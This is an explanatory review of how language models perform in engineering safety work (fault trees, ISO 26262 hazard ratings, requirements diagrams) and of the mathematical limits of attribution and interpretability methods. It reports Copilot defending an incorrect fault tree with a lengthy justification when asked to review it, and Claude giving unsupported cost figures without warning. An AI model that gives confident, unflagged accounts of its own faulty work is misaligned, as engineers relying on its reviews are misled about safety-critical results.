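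The French utility EDF tried Microsoft Copilot on fault trees, which show the combinations of component failures that make a system fail. In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024) asked Copilot for the fault tree of a system that needs at least two of its three components, A, B and C, to work. The system fails whenever any two components fail. Copilot listed the failure of A with B and of A with C, but left out B with C.

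The omission lowers the calculated probability of failure. If each component fails independently with a probability of 1 in 100, the system's failure probability is about 3 in 10,000, but the incomplete tree gives about 2 in 10,000. When Rychkov and colleagues gave the tree back to Copilot for review, it reported no error and gave a lengthy justification for the incorrect tree. When they added the word "any" before "two out of three", it found the missing pair. Copilot's review was therefore not an independent check, and its explanation only made the error look more credible.

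Rychkov and colleagues later reported in a footnote that newer models had solved all their examples at the first attempt. Trials from 2023 and 2024 are therefore not a reliable indication of what current models get wrong. More recent studies still report serious weaknesses, though mostly in tasks that require more judgement than a three-component fault tree.

In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025), Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out system safety analyses on their own, using STPA and one other method, and found weaknesses in both. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios generated for process plants made sense. The proposed safeguards were mostly procedures, such as instructions to operators, which tend to be less dependable than equipment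 such as a relief valve. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models speed up FMEA drafting and suggest new failures, but their risk scores are inconsistent and people have to validate them.

#### A test on 3,000 industrial cases

In the largest of these trials, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on hazard analyses from industrial projects under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard. Certified engineers had written the original analyses. The collection contains 3,000 cases, 1,000 of which served as the test set. All of them concern the same malfunction, a car that accelerates when it shouldn't, but the driving situation varies.

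Under the standard, an engineer rates how often the situation occurs (exposure, up to E4), how bad the injuries could be (severity, up to S3) and how well people could avoid them (controllability, where C3 is the hardest to control). A table converts the ratings into a safety level, which depends only on their sum when all three are 1 or above. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. Lower totals give QM (quality management), meaning ordinary quality procedures are enough.

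The models were good at identifying the people at risk, mostly scoring above 0.9 out of 1. They were much worse at assigning the safety level. Wu and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, which combines the share of cases at each level that a model finds with the share of its assignments to that level that are right, then averages across levels so that rare ones count equally. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.261 out of 1.

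Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard descriptions plausible, but no model scored above 0.200 for matching the experts' chain of events. The low scores may partly reflect flaws in the test. In one example, they criticise a model for omitting details from the expert's account, including a downhill road, but the scenario as printed mentions no slope.

The researchers also wrote a small set of fixed rules for comparison. The severity rule assigns S3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved and otherwise uses the difference in speed between the vehicles. Of the 18 combinations of model and prompt tested, 12 did worse than the rules on severity, 13 on controllability and five on the final level. The best model beat the rules on every rating. But anyone can read the rules and find the one that produced a rating, so using many of the models means losing this transparency without gaining accuracy.

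The models' ratings became more dangerous when they wrote out their reasoning. They assigned QM to 41.0% of the cases that the experts had put at level A, B or C when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, compared with 14.9% when they answered directly. Ordinary accuracy can hide this, because QM is a common answer in the collection. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated 44.6% of levels correctly, up from 38.7%, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.259 to 0.202.

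Some errors overstated the risk. In one case, a car was slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts judged that the driver could easily avoid a collision and rated the case E4, S3 and C1, which adds up to 8 and gives level B. A model rated controllability C3, which gave level D. Experts also disagreed with each other, though less often. Two engineers reviewed each case separately and agreed on about 90% of the ratings, and a third resolved the rest.

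#### Supplying knowledge and keeping records

Language models write more complete fault reports when they are given the relevant engineering knowledge. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) tested this on aircraft engine faults, using a separate network to make the diagnosis and a language model to write the report. The reports covered 34% of the expected chains from cause to effect when the language model relied on its stored knowledge, and 71% when the prompt included material from a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The reports were still incomplete, but a reviewer could check them against the supplied material.

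Software around the model can prevent some failures too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists typical faults of AI tools for hazard analysis. The tools cite standards that do not apply or do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, and keep no record linking a prompt to the result. The paper's own STPA tool creates a blank entry for each way each command could be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot silently skip one.

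Their tool also records the model version and a digital fingerprint of every prompt and answer, so an auditor can establish which model produced a constraint and from which prompt. It blocks the final PDF while its automatic checks report errors, unless an engineer gives a reason to override them. But the checks only match patterns in the text, so a false statement in the approved format can pass.

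### Guesses and blanks

Topcu and colleagues were troubled that Claude gave cost figures for Bulldog instead of indicating that it could not calculate them, or at least warning that they might be wrong. They expect newer models to do better in general but think unsupported estimates will be hard to eliminate. They would consider even flagging the gaps in a model's knowledge a significant improvement.

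Marking unknown values would also help with fatigue categories. Looking one up takes little reasoning, but the model must either have the correct value or mark it as unknown. Suppose a bridge has 200 weld details and a model lacks the category for 20 of them. If it guesses, any wrong categories look just like the 180 correct ones, and the engineer has to check the whole sheet to find them. If it leaves the 20 entries blank, the engineer knows which ones to check, even though the blanks don't explain how the model works.

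### Interviews with ten engineers

Shah and colleagues interviewed ten requirements engineers from regulated industries, including aerospace, cars, medical devices and energy. Their experience ranged from two years to more than twenty. Seven were using AI tools to turn written requirements into design diagrams, and three had stopped. The interviews lasted 90 to 120 minutes, and the researchers sorted 1,163 excerpts from the transcripts under 59 codes.

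Nine of the ten interviewees reported outputs they could not explain. In many of their examples, the diagram left something out without warning. An automotive engineer found no connection between the braking system and the central controller, and the tool had not flagged the omission. A medical-device engineer said that a requirement clearly called for the system to pause, but the tool left this out without explanation. Another engineer found that a tool had treated a power grid's "load balancer", which distributes electrical load, as a device for network traffic.

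To find such errors, teams compared the diagrams with the requirements by hand, often in meetings with safety experts. One telecoms engineer had planned two weeks for a design phase that took nearly six because of this work. An engineer in industrial automation said checking the output took longer than doing the job manually would have. Even a correct diagram could be hard to use. The energy engineer's team did not show AI-generated diagrams to outside stakeholders because it couldn't explain them properly.

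Shah and colleagues identify automatic source tracing as the most important feature the engineers wanted, which would let a user click on part of the diagram and see the requirement behind it. The aerospace engineer thought this could save days or even weeks. Engineers also wanted reasons that fit their field. For example, if a tool proposes removing a redundant step, it should also show that the relevant industrial standard may require the step for safety.

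The engineers mostly wanted to trace outputs to requirements they had supplied. Such tracing would expose some of the model's own additions. In one medical-device project, a tool had added a default waiting time before an alert escalated. If no requirement mentioned a waiting time, the trace would find no source for it, and the engineer would know to question it. Tracing to requirements would not show the engineer with the crane girder where a model's stored knowledge came from, which is a harder problem.

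The study is limited by its convenience sample, recruited through LinkedIn, and its reliance on the engineers' own accounts. It also covers only tools that draw diagrams, and the models behind them are old as of late 2026. The researchers asked specifically about problems caused by unexplained outputs, which probably encouraged the engineers to blame opacity. Shah and colleagues write in their discussion that validation took three times longer than planned, but the only such figure they quote comes from the telecoms engineer's project.

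### Separating opacity from error

Many of these complaints are about mistakes in the output rather than the tool's opacity. One way to separate the two is to ask what harm would remain if the output had been correct. If the diagram had included the connection to the brakes, there would have been no design flaw, however opaque the tool. The energy engineer's team would have had the same trouble even with a perfect diagram, because they could not have justified it to outsiders.

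| Case | Harm if the output had been correct | What source tracing would add |
|---|---|---|
| Missing connection to the brakes (Shah and colleagues) | None, apart from the time spent checking | A list of requirements with no counterpart in the diagram |
| Diagrams withheld from outsiders (Shah and colleagues) | The same | A justification to show them |
| Two-week phase that took nearly six (Shah and colleagues) | Some delay, since the team would still have had to check | Faster checking, by an unknown amount |
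| Temperature range for Bulldog (Topcu and colleagues) | An engineer would still have to find a basis for it | The standard behind the numbers, or a warning that there is none |
| Safety-relevant cases rated QM (Wu and colleagues) | None, apart from the time spent checking | Little, since the error lies in the judgement |

The long delay is the hardest case to explain. According to Shah and colleagues, the engineers blamed the lack of explanations rather than the tools themselves. But a tool that drops requirements needs thorough checking even if it explains its output. No one ran the same project with a more transparent tool, so it is unknown how much of the extra month came from opacity.

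In the *SAFARI* hazard ratings, models that wrote out their reasoning missed more of the cases that needed safety measures than those that did not, which is a reason not to assume that explanations prevent errors. A reviewer might catch some of these errors by reading the reasoning, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) propose measures against both problems. They observe that engineers must be able to trace and justify every design decision, while language models reveal little about their reasoning or sources. Their framework grades each use of a model by how independently the model works and how much damage a wrong output could do. For medium-risk uses, such as automated drafting of requirements, they call for both explicit validation and features that explain the model's reasoning. They have not tested the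 framework in a trial. Validation matters more for safety than explanation does, because it can catch a wrong number even when the explanation is convincing.

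## Mathematical limits of explanations

Some weaknesses of explanation methods follow from the mathematics, so better software cannot remove them. Researchers have proved several such limits, each under its own assumptions. A formula from pressure-vessel design illustrates the first.

### Shapley values for a pressure vessel

One of the leading forms of input attribution uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost among the people who ran it up. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe how it carries over to machine learning. The inputs replace the people, and the model's output replaces the cost. The score of input i is

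sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S count as present. In plain terms, one adds the inputs in every possible order, notes how much the output changes when i joins, and takes the average.

A model can't run with an input missing, so each absent input needs a stand-in value. Baseline Shapley, one version of the Shapley method, takes these values from a reference case called the baseline.

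Take a thin-walled cylindrical vessel with a radius of 500 mm. Internal pressure stretches the wall around its circumference, and the resulting hoop stress is pressure × radius / thickness. Suppose the baseline is a pressure of 1 MPa and a wall of 10 mm, and an engineer wants to know why a vessel at 2 MPa with a 5 mm wall has a stress of 200 MPa. The calculation needs four stresses:

| | 10 mm wall | 5 mm wall |
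|---|---|---|
| 1 MPa | 50 MPa | 100 MPa |
| 2 MPa | 100 MPa | 200 MPa |

Raising the pressure adds 50 MPa if it comes before thinning the wall and 100 MPa if it comes after, so pressure gets the average, a score of 75 MPa. Thinning the wall also adds 50 or 100 MPa, depending on the order, so thickness gets 75 MPa too. The two scores add up to the 150 MPa difference between the baseline and the case.

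If the baseline is instead 1 MPa and 5 mm, where the stress is 100 MPa, pressure gets a score of 100 and thickness gets 0, because the wall is equally thick in both cases. Both sets of scores are correct, but an engineer who took the zero to mean that thickness doesn't matter might thin the wall to 4 mm, which would raise the stress to 250 MPa.

The scores also don't show how the model arrived at the four stresses. A lookup table with only those four entries would get the same scores as the formula, from either baseline. So would a network that had learned the wrong rule, pressure × (150 − 10 × thickness). This rule matches the formula at all four points, but for a 15 mm wall it gives zero stress at any pressure, whereas the correct stress at 2 MPa is 67 MPa.

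For a language model, attribution also can't credit stored knowledge, because it divides the credit only among the inputs. In the crane girder example, it could score the words "70 mm" in the prompt, but not a fatigue table that the model saw only in training.

People often justify the Shapley value by a theorem showing that it is the only method that satisfies certain reasonable-looking axioms. One axiom is that the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and another is that an input the model ignores must get a score of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this uniqueness means little in practice, because researchers define an "absent" input in several ways and get very different scores.

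One alternative averages the model's output over the training examples that share the values of the inputs present, but it can give credit to inputs the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs, and this method also gave credit to the other seven. In the same way, a vessel's serial number could get credit for the vessel's stress if high-pressure vessels had their own number range.

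Even with Baseline Shapley, someone has to choose the baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the scores. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to networks that imitate physical simulations, advises users to report the baseline with the scores, because changing the baseline changes what the scores measure. This is easy to do for a vessel but harder for a paragraph of requirements, because nobody knows what a neutral paragraph would be.

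### When scores are no better than guessing

Engineers usually want to use a score to predict something, such as whether a slightly thicker wall would lower the stress the model calculates. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method that is both complete and linear can guarantee a correct prediction. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, is both, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case.

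The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the question is about. Second, the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

Now take any two behaviours within the small range, such as "stress falls as the wall thickens" and "stress rises as the wall thickens", and any rule that uses only the score to decide between them. Call the rule's worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour its specificity, and its worst-case chance of recognising the second its sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

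specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, which gets 50% on each, already reaches this limit.

To see why, we can hold the vessel's pressure at 2 MPa, so that thickness is the only input, and use a 10 mm wall as the baseline. In one model, stress falls steadily from 200 MPa at 5 mm to 100 MPa at 10 mm. In another, it rises from 200 to 220 MPa as the wall thickens from 5 to 6 mm, then falls to 100 MPa at 10 mm. For the 5 mm wall, a complete method has to give thickness a score of 200 − 100 = 100 in both models, although adding a millimetre lowers the stress in the first and raises it in the second. Linearity lets Bilodeau and colleagues use the same construction in models with many inputs.

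This worst-case result means that no rule based on these scores works for every model in the family. A particular network may still be smooth enough for its scores to indicate the right direction, as they always do in a linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They chose that family of curves, so the figure doesn't carry over to engineering models. In their experiments on trained networks, the results were mostly close to guessing, which is stronger evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

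The same paper also describes a way around these limits, which is to query the model directly. To find out whether a thicker wall lowers the calculated stress, an engineer can run the model with a 6 mm wall. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, enough queries will detect any sensitivity above a chosen size with as much certainty as the user wants. In one example, where ten inputs vary by 5% and the user wants to detect any change in output above 1%, about 20,000 runs are enough to catch over 90% of such cases with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single input would take five runs, so the number of runs rises steeply as inputs are added. The method suits engineering calculations fairly well because they often have few inputs and an engineer can usually say which one is in doubt.

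Retraining a network can also change how much it relies on each input. Designers give high-pressure vessels thicker walls, so pressure and thickness tend to rise together in real data, and two equally accurate networks may rely on them to different degrees (see the discussion of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* below). *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked by the program Lean, that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If one network relies more on pressure and the other more on thickness, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them. Leaving the two inputs unranked avoids the contradiction but makes the ranking incomplete.

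This matters less for a single frozen network, since the explanation only has to be true of that network. EASA's proposed ban on learning in service therefore helps. But the company would have to produce its explanations again after each retraining, even if the accuracy hadn't changed.

### The cost of a guaranteed explanation

Instead of scores, an engineer might ask for conditions. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define two kinds. A sufficient reason is a group of inputs that fixes the output whatever values the other inputs take. Formally, a group S is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

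f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z

where the inputs in S keep their values from the case x and the rest take theirs from z. A contrastive reason is a group of inputs that can change the output if someone changes them.

In the crane girder example, the standard's table assigns category 71 to a lengthwise attachment of 70 mm. The type of attachment and its length are together a sufficient reason for the 71. The length is a contrastive reason on its own, because shortening the plate to 50 mm changes the category to 80. If an engineer could get a model's sufficient reason for its 80 and the length wasn't in it, the engineer would know that the model would have given 80 to a plate of any length, which is much more useful to know than a score.

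Such reasons are hard to compute with a guarantee. Short ones are easier to use, so researchers look for the smallest. Thirty yes-or-no inputs can form about a billion groups, and checking one group of ten by brute force means trying about a million combinations of values for the other twenty. Cleverer algorithms can skip much of this work, but probably not in every case. According to Bassan and colleagues, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), one of the earliest studies of the question, established that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case. For neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient reason belongs to a class of problems that theorists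 believe is harder still. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is easy for decision trees and NP-hard for neural networks.

Several obvious ways to relax the problem don't help much:

- **Accepting a longer reason.** *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that it is also hard to guarantee a sufficient reason within a factor of almost √n of the smallest, where n is the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs, √n is 100.
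- **Accepting a small risk of error.** One can require the output to stay the same with a probability of, say, 95%. This makes explanations shorter, but for decision trees it makes them harder to find. Under the strict definition, it is easy to find a reason from which nothing can be dropped, and under the probabilistic one it is NP-hard.
- **Ignoring unrealistic inputs.** A vessel with a wall of 0.1 mm shouldn't affect the explanation of a real one. *Hard to Explain* (2024) finds that for the main complexity classes, this restriction leaves the problem as hard as before if the model is a neural network.

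*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) proves similar limits for explanations that give the smallest change to an input that would alter the output. The paper also discusses the implications for policymakers, since a regulator could easily demand an explanation that nobody can compute in a reasonable time.

Explanations of a model's overall behaviour can be easier to compute. Bassan and colleagues proved that, even for neural networks, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a group of inputs that is sufficient on average across a fixed dataset and from which nothing can be dropped. Adding an input to a group never makes it less sufficient on average, so the algorithm can discard inputs one by one until every remaining one is necessary. For a single output, adding an input can make the group less sufficient, and this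 method fails. But an engineer who signs a calculation needs to explain single outputs, such as the 80 for this weld.

As with the attribution theorem, hardness in the worst case doesn't mean that a particular problem is hard. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. The general problem is computationally hard, and trying every list could take a laptop until the end of the universe. On a dataset of criminal records from Florida, the program found the best list and proved it was the best in under a minute. Something similar may be possible for a small surrogate model with a dozen inputs. For a language model, the definitions need work, since someone has to decide when two differently worded hazard analyses count as the same output.

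### Several accounts that fit the same network

Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal computations rather than its inputs. Researchers often search for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour they want to explain, and then work out what each piece of it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this procedure leads to only one explanation. Borrowing a term from statistics, they called an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the agreed criteria.

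Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The network was small enough for the researchers to test every circuit in it, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. These had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. When the researchers instead took just two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

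The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would then have to show why the problem disappears at scale. That seems fair, since the problem grew with network size in their own experiments.

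Stronger tests don't necessarily solve the problem. In one popular kind of test, researchers propose an algorithm, replace part of the network's internal state with the state from a different input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To do this they need a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm will match any network. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

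1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer can still lead to every output.
4. The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

In experiments, researchers perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango; Kristi gave it to" with the right name.

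Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, and most researchers do so. But their results then depend on the assumption that networks store information linearly, which is often but not always true. The theorem also proves only that a perfect map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn that map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, so testing a map on fresh inputs remains a useful safeguard.

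The ambiguity could have practical consequences under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file the same description. He ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work, and converted the resulting circuits into short standard statements. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, and two of these picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the second most common attributed it to the late layers. Disagreement fell to 59% when he fixed the most influential setting, the measure used to evaluate a circuit.

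Part of the variation between statements comes from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in about 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the method finds something real. Mahale studied one small model and one task, and wrote the template for the statements himself. A real provider might well file a vaguer statement that stays the same across settings, but an auditor would learn less from it.

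Recent work on features, the patterns of activity that researchers associate with concepts, has the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the popular method for extracting features can break down the same network activity in more than one way. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), several different features can appear to influence the same behaviour, and there is no principled way to identify the true cause.

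Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same evidence depends on what the engineer needs to know. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest thinking in terms of an equivalence class, meaning all the hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. Suppose two accounts of the crane girder calculation place the look-up in different layers, but both trace the 80 to the row for attachments of up to 50 mm. The engineer can ignore that disagreement. A disagreement over whether the 80 came from the wrong row or from an old edition of the standard does matter, because the two explanations call for different checks. An engineering explanation therefore doesn't have to be unique, as long as all the accounts that fit the evidence lead to the same checks.

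### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly instead of explaining black boxes, at least for decisions with serious consequences. She argues that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when. It may also reproduce the model's outputs from different inputs than the model uses. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether offenders will be arrested again. Journalists imitated it with a simple model that used race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not have depended on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

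The argument works for the type of explanation Rudin has in mind, a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It doesn't show that every explanation of a black box is false, because an explanation can leave out nearly everything and still be true. For example, "The 80 came from the row for attachments of up to 50 mm" is nothing like a copy of the network, but it could be exactly right. Establishing that it is right is the hard part, and the theorems on attribution and identifiability apply to that problem.

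Rudin also argues that black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models. For structured data with meaningful inputs, Rudin finds little difference between deep networks and much simpler models. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, while being able to read the results and correct the data improved performance significantly. A list of three rules based on age and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a tool that used more than 130 factors. Interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, but Rudin considers this a small burden compared with the harm a flawed decision can do.

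### Defences of approximate explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that doctors can still benefit from them. An approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how the output would change with different data, which is a kind of functional understanding. It can help doctors and AI systems make more accurate decisions together, as it did in one trial with radiologists. It can also help a doctor justify a decision, if the hospital also knows how reliable the system is and how its developers built it. Hatherley and colleagues add that people rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match the process that led to the experts' judgements.

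Oh (2024) makes a related case for science in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. Scientists learn a great deal from simplified models that are strictly false. Similarly, an approximate explanation of a network can suggest a hypothesis about the world that they can test by experiment. The explanation does not have to describe the network perfectly, because what matters is how well it holds up against the phenomenon. Oh explicitly excludes generative models because they raise problems of their own.

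Oh's argument applies well to engineering wherever an independent check exists. If attribution suggests that a surrogate model's stress depends mainly on wall thickness, the engineer can vary the thickness in the original simulation and check whether the stress really does. A false explanation then wastes some time but does no harm. The argument applies poorly to hazard analysis, where there may be no experiment to run and people could stop looking once they have a plausible explanation.

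The functional understanding that Hatherley and colleagues describe is also useful, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem means the engineer should confirm it by querying the model before relying on it. Hatherley and colleagues' point about justification is the weakest in this setting. A heat map might help a doctor defend a judgement, but an engineer has to justify a fatigue category by citing the clause or test it came from, and an approximate account of a network can't supply either. The comparison with human experts doesn't help much either, since an engineer's calculation has to withstand checking without the engineer's account of how they thought of it.

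Rudin's case is strongest for the structured parts of engineering work. Hoop stress has a formula and fatigue categories have a table, so there is little reason to let a language model supply either from stored knowledge. Her case is weaker for drafting requirements or hazard analyses, which a short list of rules cannot produce. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to extend the approach to text. Because equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for the same input, it builds a fixed library of concepts into the model so that different training runs at least express their explanations in the same terms.

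Rudin also proposed two rules for high-stakes uses. The stricter would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would only require companies to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. A design office could adopt the milder rule straight away for tasks with a definite answer, such as rating the severity of a hazard. On such tasks, the fixed rules in the *SAFARI* trial often beat the language models.

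## Experiments on attribution methods and model internals

A simple way to test an explanation method is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, the explanation can't depend on anything the model learned. Such experiments are needed because the theorems on attribution mostly cover worst cases and don't establish how the methods perform on ordinary trained networks.

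### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, until none of the learned weights remained. After each step, they computed a new saliency map.

When the researchers scrambled the network's weights, the plain gradient map, which marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, changed too. The map from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, also changed. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers were scrambled. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. The maps from both guided methods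 closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the outline was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, lost all correlation with the originals almost immediately, but someone looking at the map could easily have missed this.

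In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks scored above 95% on the training images and no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in each image, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task confounded the earlier results. In its experiments, one network learned to name the shape in images that contained both a shape and a digit, and another learned to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps were clearly different from those of a random network. The paper accepts that a map must depend on the model, but it makes a pass or fail less informative because the result can change with the images. Engineers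 using the test should run it on the actual network and on typical inputs.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most, the order of their importance, or the direction of their effect, but not when only the raw scores differed, since the methods use different scales.

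Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets and several types of model, and found that the methods often disagreed. Their measures included feature agreement, which is the share of the top k inputs that two methods have in common, and rank agreement, which counts only those in the same position. For example, if one method ranks the inputs to a vessel's stress as pressure, thickness and radius, and another ranks them as pressure, radius and temperature, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3.

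They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Methods can disagree without any of them being faulty, because their explanations can be correct answers to slightly different questions, as with the two baselines for the pressure vessel. But an engineer who picks the explanation that looks most sensible is judging plausibility rather than faithfulness.

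### Attribution for language models

For text, researchers usually test an attribution method by deleting the words it scores highest and measuring how quickly the model's original answer becomes less likely. They treat a faster drop as a sign that the attribution is more faithful.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of changing the input, within a stated tolerance, and the changes must be of a kind the model was trained on. It argues that gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people want to know the effect of larger ones, such as removing a word. Deletion-type methods fail the second because text with gaps is unlike the training text.

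*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested several methods on generated biographies and found that deletion was an insensitive test for all of them, because a model can write plausible text from stored knowledge after the supporting sentences are removed. Similarly, a model that used a supplied fatigue table might still give the right category after an engineer deletes the table.

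Comparing methods fairly is also difficult. On a test that keeps the high-scoring words, a method that gives high scores to half the words can do better than one that picks out three, because it leaves more of the text in place. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making every method retain the same expected amount of information. The corrected comparison shows that some methods find a small set of words that is enough for the answer, others find broad evidence, and others spread their scores over nearly everything.

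*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses a graph to account for how the words a model has already written influence the next ones, instead of linking each output word straight to the prompt. In tests on two datasets with two 8-billion-parameter models, adding the graph improved all five underlying attribution methods in all 40 comparisons. The average improvement was 11% overall and 16% on mathematics questions. These are relative gains on deletion-type tests, so they show that the graph helps but not that the resulting attribution scores are accurate enough for an engineer to rely on.

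### Attribution for engineering surrogates

Surrogate models are easier to test because an engineer can check them against the simulation. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, recommends SHAP for engineering diagnostics but warns that the scores for an optimised design are accurate only if the surrogate is accurate everywhere. This is hard to achieve because optimisation tends to push a design towards the edge of the training data, where the surrogate had the fewest examples to learn from.

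*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compared the SHAP scores of different types of surrogate and found that surrogates with similar prediction errors tended to have similar scores. The paper argues that if several different models agree on both predictions and explanations, they are very unlikely to have all learned the same artefact. This agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because all the surrogates learn from the same correlations. If high-pressure vessels in the training data always have thick walls, for example, every surrogate may divide importance between pressure and wall thickness in the same misleading way.

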